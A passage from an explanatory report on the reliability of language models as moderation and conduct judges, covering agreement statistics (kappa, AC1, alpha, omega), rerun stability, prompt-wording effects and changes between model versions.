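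Geijer and colleagues list four choices behind every ICC and warn that readers can't interpret the result without knowing them. Two are especially relevant to reruns. An ICC can describe a single run or the average of several, and only the lower, single-run figure applies if a platform acts on one verdict. It can also measure consistency, which ignores a constant shift in scores, or agreement, which counts it. If one model scores every comment half a point more harshly than another, the two are perfectly consistent, but some comments will cross the removal threshold only under the harsher model.

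For yes-or-no verdicts, the ICC and kappa are closely related. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) note in *Beyond kappa* that one version of kappa is the intraclass correlation calculated on such data. *krippendorffsalpha*, a paper on a statistics package of that name, similarly derives alpha for numerical scores from an ICC formula. If a flag counts as 1 and a clearance as 0, the 0.58 therefore means that about 58% of the variance in verdicts comes from lasting differences between the comments and 42% from chance in the individual runs. On a forum where flag probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, kappa would be only 0.33.

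Schroeder and Wood-Doughty used a different coefficient, *McDonald's omega*, on three small open models that picked the best of five AI answers. Omega assumes that every run reflects one underlying "true" judgment plus independent error:

ω = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σθ)

Here λ is how strongly a run reflects the underlying judgment and θ is the run's error variance. With 100 runs on 55 questions, omega was 1 at temperature zero, where all the outputs were identical, and between 0.42 and 0.80 at higher temperatures. Omega didn't always fall as temperature rose. For Llama 3 8B on one set of reasoning questions, it rose from 0.66 at a temperature of 0.25 to 0.71 at a temperature of 1.

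These values are hard to interpret. Omega measures the reliability of the total of all 100 runs, which should be far higher than the reliability of any single run. If the runs are equally good, an omega of 0.7 means that two single runs correlate at only about 0.02, which would make single verdicts nearly worthless. More likely, the method doesn't fit the data. Omega is computed from numbers, but the verdicts were letters from A to E in an arbitrary order, so the result may depend on which number each letter was assigned. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty also put all replies without a verdict in one category, which they say probably makes omega too high.

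### The dispute over rare violations

Most comments on most forums break no rules, and statisticians have long disagreed about how to use kappa when one verdict is much more common than the other. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an example in which two raters both find a trait in 118 of 125 people and disagree about the other seven. They agree 94.4% of the time, but Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa, is −0.03, slightly worse than chance.

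In their study of AI judges, Norman and colleagues found that kappa was exactly 0 for every judge on one benchmark until they shuffled the answers. The benchmark's standard set-up puts the better answer first in every item. A judge that picks the first answer 95% of the time is then right 95% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance is also 95%, because the correct label never varies.

Gwet argues that kappa overestimates chance. Two raters can agree by luck only if at least one of them is guessing, and on most items neither is. When someone does guess between two categories, the raters match half the time. Gwet estimates how much guessing there is from how evenly the verdicts are split, with a 50–50 split as the sign of pure guesswork. If π is the overall share of flags, the chance term works out at 2π(1 − π), and the resulting coefficient is AC1. For the 1,000 comments, the chance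 term is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095:

AC1 = (0.96 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.96

*Prevalence-adjusted kappa* is a simpler alternative that sets chance agreement at 50% for every yes-or-no question. It equals twice the percent agreement minus 1, here 0.92, so it adds no information to percent agreement.

Part of Gwet's argument applies well to reruns. When a model clears a remark about the weather twice, the matching verdicts aren't due to chance, yet kappa counts nearly all the agreement on the 930 cleared comments as chance agreement.

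Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, find it counterintuitive that AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, since 2π(1 − π) is the rate at which two unrelated raters would disagree. For a given percent agreement, AC1 also rises as violations become rarer, while kappa falls. Gwet had calculated that AC1 is less biased than kappa, but Vach and Gerke point out that the "true" value in that comparison came from the framework behind AC1, so AC1 was bound to do well. They also warn against describing AC1 with the verbal labels that researchers use for kappa, such as "substantial".

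Their most serious objection is that AC1 can be close to 1 even when the two raters' verdicts are unrelated. In moderation, for example, this could happen if the two runs had flagged completely different sets of 50 comments, as long as the batch was large enough.

| | 30 flags in common | No flags in common |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 96% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | −0.05 |
| AC1 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
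| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Re-flag failure rate | 40% | 100% |

A platform that relied on AC1 would see 0.89 and might well be satisfied, even though not one flag survived a rerun.

Gwet's side replies that kappa can change when the judge doesn't. For example, if a model flags every real violation with probability 0.9 and every innocent comment with probability 0.1, two runs agree on 82% of comments however many violations there are. But kappa is 0.64 if half the comments are violations and 0.25 if 5% are. Gwet would call this a fault in kappa, since the model's flagging probabilities are the same in both cases.

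But the re-flag failure rate rises from 18% to 64% in the same example, because most flags are now on innocent comments and don't repeat. AC1 rises too, from 0.64 to 0.76. Flags are less reliable when violations are rare, and kappa reflects this while AC1 moves in the wrong direction. Vach and Gerke's argument is therefore the stronger one for moderation. Kappa still shouldn't be used to compare judges on two forums with different rates of violations. The simplest remedy is to publish the four counts in the original table, so that readers can calculate the re-flag failure rate and whichever coefficient they prefer.

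### An audit of 21 judges

Norman and colleagues ran the largest study of these statistics on language models, collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 models at temperature zero in March and April 2026. The models compared pairs of AI answers, so none of the results concern human conduct.

The study's main finding is about agreement with human labels, not agreement between reruns. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons labelled by experts, every judge's score fell by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points when Norman and colleagues replaced the raw match rate with kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.51, compared with a raw match rate of 85%. The average drop was about 24 points on a second benchmark and 10 on a third.

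Chance correction probably explains only part of the gap between the raw match rate and kappa on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third, since the possible verdicts are A, B and tie. A match rate of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. That lower figure would require chance agreement of about 71%, which is impossible with evenly balanced labels. They left human ties out of the match rate and seem to have kept them in kappa, so much of the gap may come from ties. RewardBench, the benchmark where they shuffled the answers, gives a cleaner comparison. Kappa there was 6 to 21 points below the match rate, only slightly more than a chance level of 50% would predict.

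The results on reruns don't have this problem. Norman and colleagues had the models judge the same pairs three to five times with caching off and calculated Krippendorff's alpha across the runs. They also swapped the order of the two answers and counted how often the verdict changed. The table gives results for four of the judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers.

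| Judge | Rerun alpha, MT-Bench | Changed on swap | Rerun alpha, JudgeBench | Changed on swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19% | 0.979 | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12% | 0.915 | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 4% | 0.978 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 4% | 0.974 | 2% |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability in the study and also the strongest position bias. Each answer appeared once in each position, so neither position should have won more than half the time, but one of them won about 69% of Qwen's verdicts on MT-Bench. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash was about 63%. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same alpha, but swapping the answers changed Qwen's verdict 18 times as often.

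Some of these alphas may be higher than users would get in practice. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited built-in reasoning in most of the models that have it, which leaves less room for variation.

### What a rerun holds fixed

A moderation prompt usually contains one comment rather than two answers, but whoever sets it up still makes arbitrary choices about whether to put "violation" or "no violation" first, how to phrase the rule and which model to use. Every rerun repeats those choices, so any effect they have on the verdict is the same each time, and the coefficient counts it as agreement.

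Suppose a model judges the same 1,000 comments under two wordings of a forum's civility rule. With each wording, it flags the same 50 comments on every run, so kappa between reruns is 1. But if only 30 comments are flagged under both wordings, kappa between the wordings is 0.58, and 40% of the people sanctioned under one wording would not have been sanctioned under the other. Rerunning the model with a single wording would never reveal this difference. The same calculation applies to two models, or two versions of one model.

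Biskupski and Kleber acknowledge that repeating identical inputs at temperature zero, as their study does, may not reflect real-world variability. They suggest testing judges with reworded inputs that keep the same meaning. A rerun coefficient also doesn't carry over to other material. Gemini 2.5 Flash's alpha fell from 0.988 on MT-Bench to 0.915 on JudgeBench.

Researchers can make alpha cover more sources of variation by changing the prompt wording or the model between runs and calculating it over all the runs. An alpha of 0.6 from such a mixture would show that something other than the comments affects the verdicts, but it wouldn't identify the cause. Geijer and colleagues note that alpha doesn't distinguish a systematic difference between raters from random variation. The distinction matters to a forum because rerunning the model reduces only the random part. Telling the two apart requires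 splitting the variance into components for the comments, the runs, the prompts and the models.

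## Reruns and rewording in verdicts on tone, civility and fault

Most of the figures so far come from models grading AI answers. A smaller group of studies had models judge people, asking whether a protester's post was toxic, whether a tweet was hate speech or who was to blame for a quarrel. The models' verdicts mostly stayed the same when researchers repeated the same request, except on disputes chosen for being hard. The verdicts changed more often when researchers changed the prompt, even when the change added no information about what anyone had said or done.

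### Repeating the request

*Benchmarking LLMs in Political Content Text-Annotation* (González-Bustamante, 2024), an early test of civility labels, tested 15 models on 1,000 Spanish-language Twitter posts about protests in Argentina and Chile. The models judged whether each post was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make somebody leave the discussion. The best performers then labelled the posts again at the lowest temperature, at 0.25 and at 1.00. Open models run on a local computer repeated every label at the lowest temperature (a Krippendorff's alpha of 1) but were less consistent at the higher settings. OpenAI's models were never perfectly consistent. Their alphas stayed fairly high at every temperature, except for GPT-4's, which fluctuated so much that González-Bustamante advised against using it for this task. The study took 0.80 as the minimum for reliable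 labels, and its human coders reached 0.944.

These models are now old, and the sample probably had a larger share of borderline posts than an ordinary forum would. It contained equal numbers of posts from each fifth of the toxicity range, as scored by Perspective API, so 200 of the 1,000 posts scored between 0.41 and 0.60.

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent test, gives a similar result for reruns. Seven models labeled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, with each prompt run three times at a temperature of 1. The median Fleiss' kappa was 0.91. For a model that flags 30% of the tweets, that means two runs disagree on about 4% of all the tweets. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was much less consistent, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.80 depending on the prompt.

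Some judgments of tone vary even less between reruns. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labelled 1,000 texts for empathy twice, and the two sets of labels had an alpha of 0.99.

Hard legal disputes are at the other extreme. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US federal appeals in which a judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model changed the names, summarised the facts and gave each side's best arguments equal strength. Three other models then decided which party should win, 20 times per case at temperature zero. Deciding a lawsuit does not always involve judging conduct, but 10 of the 24 cases on which all three models were inconsistent were criminal.

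| Model | Verdict changed at least once in 20 runs | Possible range of average pair disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 1.1–5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 4.3–22.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 5.0–26.5% |

Because the middle column depends on the number of runs, the last column converts it to the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If 20 runs split 19 to 1 between the two parties, 10% of pairs disagree. If they split 10 to 10, 53% do. GPT-4o and Gemini had many cases that changed only once or twice, so their true figures are probably in the lower part of the range, which is still high for temperature zero.

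A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The two answers in each pair weighed the arguments differently. One case depended on whether a limit on commercial speech was broader than necessary. Models upheld the limit when they classed it as narrow enough, and otherwise ruled for the other side. Reasonable judges had also split on these cases, so a changed verdict is not evidence of bad reasoning, although it does change which party wins.

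Different models were unstable on different cases. All three were unstable on 24 cases, compared with an expected 11.5 if their instability had been unrelated, but the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18. So researchers can't assume that the cases that are borderline for one model will be borderline for another. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also ran o1 on 50 of the cases. It changed its verdict on 14 (28%), a lower rate than GPT-4o's even though o1 ran at a temperature of 1.

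Studies of AI output report agreement between reruns that is at least as poor. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models judge AI-written text, rather than human conduct, three times each. When the models decided whether a summary was faithful to its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. When they chose the better of two chatbot conversations, it was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, in the same order. Even Qwen gave the same answer in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations, so two runs would disagree, on average, on at least 26%.

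The same models were much steadier on some qualities than others. DeepSeek and Qwen rated the coherence of summaries consistently but not their fluency. This may be partly because nearly all AI summaries are fluent, and alpha tends to be low when the items being rated differ little.

Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, found that instability also depends on the item. Five models again judged AI output rather than human conduct, scoring a company chatbot's answers ten times each on a scale from 0 to 1. At a temperature of 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave most answers full marks for accuracy in nearly every run, but its scores for a few jumped between 0 and 1. Setting the temperature to zero removed almost all of Gemini's variation but very little of that in two Claude models.

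### The same quarrel, edited

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the most thorough study of how rewording affects judgments of conduct. They collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged each original post three times at a temperature of 0.4. The models then judged 11 versions of each post edited by Gemini 2.5 Flash, producing about 129,000 more verdicts.

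Three of the edits were *surface edits*, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather. Two retold the story, one in the third person and one in the first person without the forum's slang. The other six added a sentence meant to sway the judge, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

On a smaller sample, the researchers kept the story the same and changed the instructions. The models normally gave a verdict and then explained it. In one variation the models explained first, and in another the researchers moved the instructions to the system message, where developers put standing instructions.

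| Model | Three reruns not unanimous | Surface edits | Retellings | Explanation first | Instructions in system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

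Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within the noise of reruns, since the 7.5% for surface edits is inside the first column's range of 4% to 13%. But the two columns aren't directly comparable, because three runs are more likely to include a disagreement than a single verdict is to differ from the majority.

Suppose a model switches between two verdicts on a dispute and gives the less common one 10% of the time. Three runs do not all agree 27% of the time (3 × 0.1 × 0.9), while a fourth run differs from the majority of the first three 12% of the time. The second figure is the fair comparison for surface edits. It is close to one third of the first when the verdict almost never changes, and rises to two thirds when the two verdicts are equally likely.

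| Model | Not unanimous | Comparable rerun rate | Surface edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% | 7.5% |

By this comparison, the claim fails for three of the four models. It could still be right for DeepSeek, but only if most of its unstable disputes were close to coin tosses. For GPT-4.1 and Claude, surface edits changed more verdicts than reruns did, even by the larger measure of rerun noise. Averaged over the four models, a surface edit changed roughly two to five more verdicts per hundred than a rerun would have.

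Some of that excess comes from edits that weren't trivial. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited stories, of all kinds, and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict. But one reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 stories and the other in 8. In a post about body image, Gemini removed a "non-essential" sentence that gave the narrator's height and weight.

The retellings had a much larger effect, which the researchers attributed to narrative viewpoint. But the original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person retelling changed the forum's language and not the viewpoint, and it still altered 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. The retellings also came with different instructions, which did not mention Reddit and replaced the forum's labels, such as "Not the Asshole", with labels such as "not at fault". Changing only the instructions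 can alter more than a fifth of verdicts, so the retellings' 24.3% can't be attributed to viewpoint alone.

The added sentences changed 10.8% of verdicts on average. These changes are harder to call unreliability, because a narrator who admits to having behaved this way before has given the judge new evidence. Some of the effects were still strange. When one man described trying to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea, which gave her severe anxiety, three of the four models found nobody at fault. In the edited version, he ended by saying that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, instead of asking whether he had, and three of the models found him at fault. Across all the disputes, adding this kind of self-defence raised the share of narrators found at fault by 1.9 percentage points.

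*Safer or Luckier?* found that apologetic language alone could skew a language model's choice of the safer AI answer by up to 98%. When judging a quarrel between people, it is fair to consider whether someone apologised, so researchers who test judges of conduct first have to decide which wording should affect the verdict.

### Changing only the instructions

Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system message changed 22.5%. Reruns can't detect this sensitivity to the prompt, as GPT-4.1 shows most clearly. It was the most consistent of the four models across reruns, with three matching verdicts on 96.1% of disputes, but moving the instructions changed 39% of its verdicts, the most of any model.

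These numbers are rough estimates from 100 disputes per model, so GPT-4.1's 39% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The study describes the relocated instructions as identical, but the printed system message defines the verdicts more briefly than the original prompt, so the wording changed along with the position. Some verdicts would also have changed on a rerun of the original prompt.

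The sample was also harder than the forum as a whole. It had equal numbers of disputes for each of four verdicts, whereas 55.6% of verdicts in the full collection were "other at fault", by far the most stable type. The study reports how often each type of verdict changed under at least one of its alternative prompts, one of which had no instructions. Those rates average 71% in the balanced sample but would average about 58% with the forum's usual mix of verdicts. If the other prompt effects shrank in proportion, the 23% figure would fall to about 19%.

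The changes were more than noise, because most went in the same direction. Across the two variations that kept the instructions, 940 verdicts moved from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 295 moved the other way. Reruns of the original prompt produced more balanced changes, with 20 towards clearing and 15 towards blame, though these numbers are small. Rearranging a prompt may therefore change how many people the model blames, as well as which ones.

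Removing the instructions, so that the model saw only the story, changed 55% of verdicts. The models often offered sympathy or practical advice instead of a judgment. They found the narrator solely at fault in 9.2% of cases, down from 38.2%, and gave no verdict in 21%. Some of the 55% is classification error, because another model had to sort these replies into the five categories and its agreement with two human reviewers was poor (kappas of 0.36 and 0.47). But the drop in blame is too large to be explained by classification error alone, and it matters for anyone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel without telling it to act as a judge.

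Reiter and colleagues also found that labels changed more between prompts than between reruns, in their case for tweets. They kept the definitions of offensive language and hate speech fixed and varied three other choices, giving 12 versions of the task. They asked the two questions separately or together in either order, showed the tweets singly or in groups of six, and either requested a confidence score or didn't. The median kappa was 0.76 between versions and 0.91 between reruns. For a model that flags 30% of tweets, those values correspond to disagreement on about 10% of tweets between versions and about 4% between reruns.

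Rerun noise affects this comparison less than the one for disputes, because Reiter and colleagues took the majority label from three runs before comparing two versions, which filters out many one-off changes. The measure of reruns didn't use majority labels, so the real gap between the effects of rewording and rerunning is probably wider than the kappas suggest.

Even minor prompt choices affected how many tweets the models flagged. Grouping tweets in sixes lowered the average share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points. Asking for a confidence score raised that share by 2.3 points and lowered the share labelled hate speech by 1.0 point. No simple correction would work for every model, because grouping increased hate-speech labels for three models and reduced them for the other four.

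Reasoning models, which write out a longer chain of thought before answering, also change their verdicts on disputes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four of them and found overall rates of changed verdicts of 17.2% for o3-mini, 18.3% for Claude with extended thinking, 18.7% for DeepSeek R1 and 22.9% for QwQ-32B. The average of 19.4% is a little below the 22% to 28% of verdicts that differed between pairs of structured prompts for the ordinary models. Reasoning models may therefore be slightly steadier, but the comparison is loose, and the study gives no separate rerun rate for them.

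The written reasoning helped to identify hard cases. In 45.8% of the chains of thought that the researchers could read, the model rechecked its conclusion or considered another interpretation. Where a model did this under all three prompts, its verdicts agreed across the prompts only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% where it never did. When one model rechecked its verdict on a dispute, the others usually did too, so the rechecking was probably a response to something difficult in the dispute itself rather than the cause of the instability.

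### Which verdicts change

Verdicts that put all the blame on the other party were the most stable, and those that blamed everyone or no one were the least. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that edits to the story changed 8.9% of "other at fault" verdicts, 29.8% of "self at fault", 50.6% of "all at fault" and 54.0% of "no one at fault".

The order is plausible, but the rates can't all be correct averages over every edit. If 55.6% of verdicts are in the most stable group and the rest change at least 29.8% of the time, the overall rate would be at least 18%. The study reports an overall rate of 12.4%, which matches its separate results for surface edits, retellings and added sentences. Elsewhere the paper gives a rate of 30.2% for "no one at fault", which fits the overall rate better than 54.0% does.

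Some changes would not matter to the person asking, such as a move from "self at fault" to "all at fault", which still blames the narrator. Of the verdicts that changed when the story was edited, 58% switched between blaming and clearing the narrator. Since 12.4% of verdicts changed overall, about seven in every hundred switched in this way. The share of changes that did so ranged from 28% for GPT-4.1 to 78% for Qwen, partly because Qwen seldom used the verdicts in between.

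Disputes whose verdicts varied across reruns were also more likely to get a different verdict when edited. The researchers ran 200 disputes 15 times each. They measured how widely the verdicts spread across 14 of the runs and used that spread to predict whether edits would change the verdict from the remaining run. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Reruns can therefore identify some of the disputes that rewording will affect, but they miss many others, especially with a model as repeatable as GPT-4.1.

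### Why a moderation benchmark looks steadier

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this. The study gave models posts from the social network Bluesky with four versions of its policy. The shortest had only the definitions of the labels, in 242 words, and the longest added general principles and detailed rules, for a total of about 3,000 words. At temperature zero, Gemma 4's decision on whether to flag a post was the same under all four versions for 95% of posts, and Qwen3.5's was the same for 96%.

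The kind of posts used explains most of the contrast. They were a random sample of Bluesky's traffic, and human reviewers considered only 2.7% of them unsafe, so most would be allowed under any reasonable version of the policy. The disputes came from a forum where people go because they aren't sure who was right.

The share of verdicts that change with the prompt can depend heavily on how many items are borderline. Suppose that changing the prompt alters the verdict on half of all borderline items and on no others. If 10% of the items are borderline, 5% of verdicts change. If 46% are borderline, 23% change, even though the judge is equally sensitive to the prompt in both cases.

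The rate of change also depends on the number of possible verdicts. Majumdar and colleagues counted only whether a post was flagged, while the disputes had five verdicts. About half of the changes caused by rearranging the instructions were between blaming and clearing the narrator, so a two-way count would reduce the 23% for disputes to about 12%.

The 95% also looks less reassuring to someone whose post was flagged. The study's precision and recall imply that the two models flagged only about 4% of the random posts under the full policy, so roughly as many posts changed status between versions as ended up flagged. Most of these changes were from flagged to cleared, and the study reports that detailed rules roughly halved flagging rates. A user whose post a model flagged under the short policy therefore had about an even chance of being cleared under the full one.

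Adding rules is supposed to change some verdicts, unlike moving an instruction to another part of the prompt. The detailed policy allows harsh criticism with substance, as well as crude language that isn't aimed at a person. A model that stopped flagging such posts once given those exceptions was applying the policy correctly.

Civility was a small part of the test, since only three of Bluesky's labels, "rude", "intolerance" and "threat", are mainly about how people treat each other. Most cover sexual or graphic images. Majumdar and colleagues also had the models choose the right label for 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated. Most labels stayed the same as the policy grew, but "rude" was one of the two that changed most often. A forum that uses a model to apply its civility rule should expect less stability than the overall 95%.

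### Numbers, letters and the direction of a scale

When the verdict is a score, the choice of scale can change the result. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey reports tests by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, in which models rated how sexist a text was. The same text, rated on the same criterion, averaged 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale from A to E. A platform that imposed a sanction for any score of 3 or more would do so only under the second scale.

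A stood for high sexism, so the letter scale ran from worst to best, and the difference isn't purely due to using letters instead of numbers. Padolsey suggests that models have learned from sources such as star ratings that a higher number is better, which makes them less likely to give bad behaviour a high number. A fair test of that idea would also reverse the number scale. The essay doesn't give the number of ratings behind the two averages, so they are more useful as a warning than as an estimate of the usual effect.

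*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) gives firmer figures, but for text scoring in general, not just judgments of conduct. It varied one feature of a rating scale at a time and converted the scores to a common range. Switching between whole-number ratings and a continuous scale moved 19.2% of texts into a different category. Changing the number of points moved 18.2%, and adding or removing negative numbers moved 20.3%. The average score shifted by only about a tenth of the scale in each case, so many of the texts that changed category must have been near a boundary.

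Ambiguous labels on a scale can also make scores vary. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) uses a seven-point toxicity scale on which 6 is "highly toxic" and 7 is "very toxic", two phrases that many people would put in the opposite order. The descriptions don't resolve the ambiguity, because level 6 covers explicit discrimination and severe verbal attacks, while level 7 covers hate speech but also anything that many people would probably find offensive. A model could justify either score for the same insult, so a slight change in the prompt might move it from one to the other.

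## What changes when the model or its version changes

A forum that keeps its rule, prompt and settings the same can still get different verdicts when the model changes. The forum may choose to switch models, or the provider may withdraw the old version or update it without changing its name. The new model may judge every comment more harshly, or it may rank them differently by severity, and these two effects need different remedies.

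### Severity and order

Suppose three models score six comments for incivility from 0 to 1, and the forum removes anything that scores 0.5 or more.

| Comment | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Removed | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 5 |

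Model B scores every comment 0.15 higher than model A. The forum can correct this difference in *severity* by raising the cut score for model B to 0.65. Model C gives the same six scores as model A but swaps those of comments 2 and 5, which is *reordering*. Models A and C have the same average score and remove the same number of comments, so neither figure reveals the swap. No cut score can make model C's removals match model A's, because any cut low enough to remove comment 2 under model C also removes comment 5.

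If two models differ only in severity, every changed verdict goes in the same direction. If verdicts on whether to keep or remove comments change in both directions, the models must rank the comments differently, unless the changes are noise between runs.

Differences in severity also appear with real posts. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on tweets that human annotators had labelled. When the prompt asked for a verdict without defining antisemitism, Google's two Gemma 3 models caught most of the antisemitic tweets, but many of their flags were wrong. The models answered only yes or no, so raising a cut score could not reduce the over-flagging.

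### Seven systems and the same sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on about 1.3 million artificial sentences: four general language models, two moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective API. Each hostile sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added a hostile phrase, usually followed by a call to exclude or harm the group. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 hostile sentences, and each system scored them from 0 to 1.

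The average score for hostile sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service, which suggests that the systems differ greatly in severity. The averages for two of the groups show that the systems also differ in other ways.

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
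| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's service gave the lowest scores for one group and the second highest for the other, so it isn't consistently harsher or milder than the rest. But all six systems scored hostility to Christians higher than hostility to the other group. OpenAI's service also had an unusually wide spread of scores, which could produce this pattern without any change in order.

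The control sentences give clearer evidence of reordering. Some of them praised a group but named it with a slur. Claude scored praise that used slurs for Black people between 0.855 and 0.998, well above its average of 0.538 for hostile sentences about "woke people". OpenAI's service scored the same praise between 0.018 and 0.142, well below its average of 0.417 for those hostile sentences. The two systems rank these two kinds of sentence in opposite orders, so no change of cut score would reconcile them.

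Either order is defensible. A ban on hate speech could cover slurs in any context, or only hostile statements. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the models no definition, so each had to use its own. The models would probably disagree less if they were applying a platform's written rule that specified whether slurs are banned in every context.

The gaps between average scores also don't translate directly into different verdicts, because each system has its own scale. Mistral's service flagged a sentence when its score exceeded 0.629, whereas OpenAI's cutoff was about 0.40. OpenAI's service would therefore flag a sentence it scored at 0.5, but Mistral's would not. A forum that switched services but kept its old cutoff could change its standard by accident.

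### Equally accurate models, different verdicts

Models trained on the same data can also contradict each other. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, studied an earlier form of the problem in small language models trained to label text as toxic or not. They trained one model 40 times on the same examples, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the model's final layer and the order of the examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published model of the same type.

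At least two of the 35 versions disagreed on 34.2% of the test texts, and an average pair disagreed on 8.3%. For 16 versions of a second model, the figures were 23.9% and 6.9%. For both models, the higher figure depends on the number of versions compared, just as the equivalent figure for reruns depends on the number of reruns.

Gomez and colleagues compare the 34% to a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin. This exaggerates the problem, since they estimate that the versions split about 86% to 14% on a typical disputed text. The test texts were also hard, and the published model's accuracy on them ranged from 58% to 83%. But ambiguity can't explain all the disagreement, because the versions sometimes contradicted each other even on texts that human annotators had labelled unanimously.

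Reruns can't reveal this problem, because the random choice happened once, during training. Providers also retrain their models between versions, so an update could change many individual verdicts without making the model better or worse overall.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested whether newer or larger models are better judges. The models judged AI answers, so the results don't directly concern human conduct. The study compared four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7, on three sets of paired answers. Accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the nine changes was statistically significant. M2.7, the newest, was the most sensitive to the order of the answers, changing 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped.

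Four Qwen3 models differed in size rather than release date. On a set designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46.3% at 1.7 billion parameters to 61.7% at 4 billion. Gains above 4 billion parameters were smaller and less regular, and on another set the 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the smallest model.

The MiniMax releases may have given different verdicts even though the change between them wasn't significant. Yang and colleagues used *McNemar's test*, which looks only at items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and checks whether the gains outnumber the losses by more than chance would explain. If a new release corrected 50 verdicts out of 1,000 but got 50 wrong that the old release had right, its accuracy would stay the same and the test would find no significant change, even though 100 people on a forum would have received a different verdict.

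Running a judge several times and taking a majority vote helped little, because a judge that got an item wrong once usually got it wrong again. On the misleading set, the correlation between errors on repeated runs was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax, where 1 means the errors always coincide. Predictions that treated the votes as independent missed the real accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they allowed for the correlation. An operator therefore can't count on extra runs to make up for a worse release.

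### When one model can stand in for another

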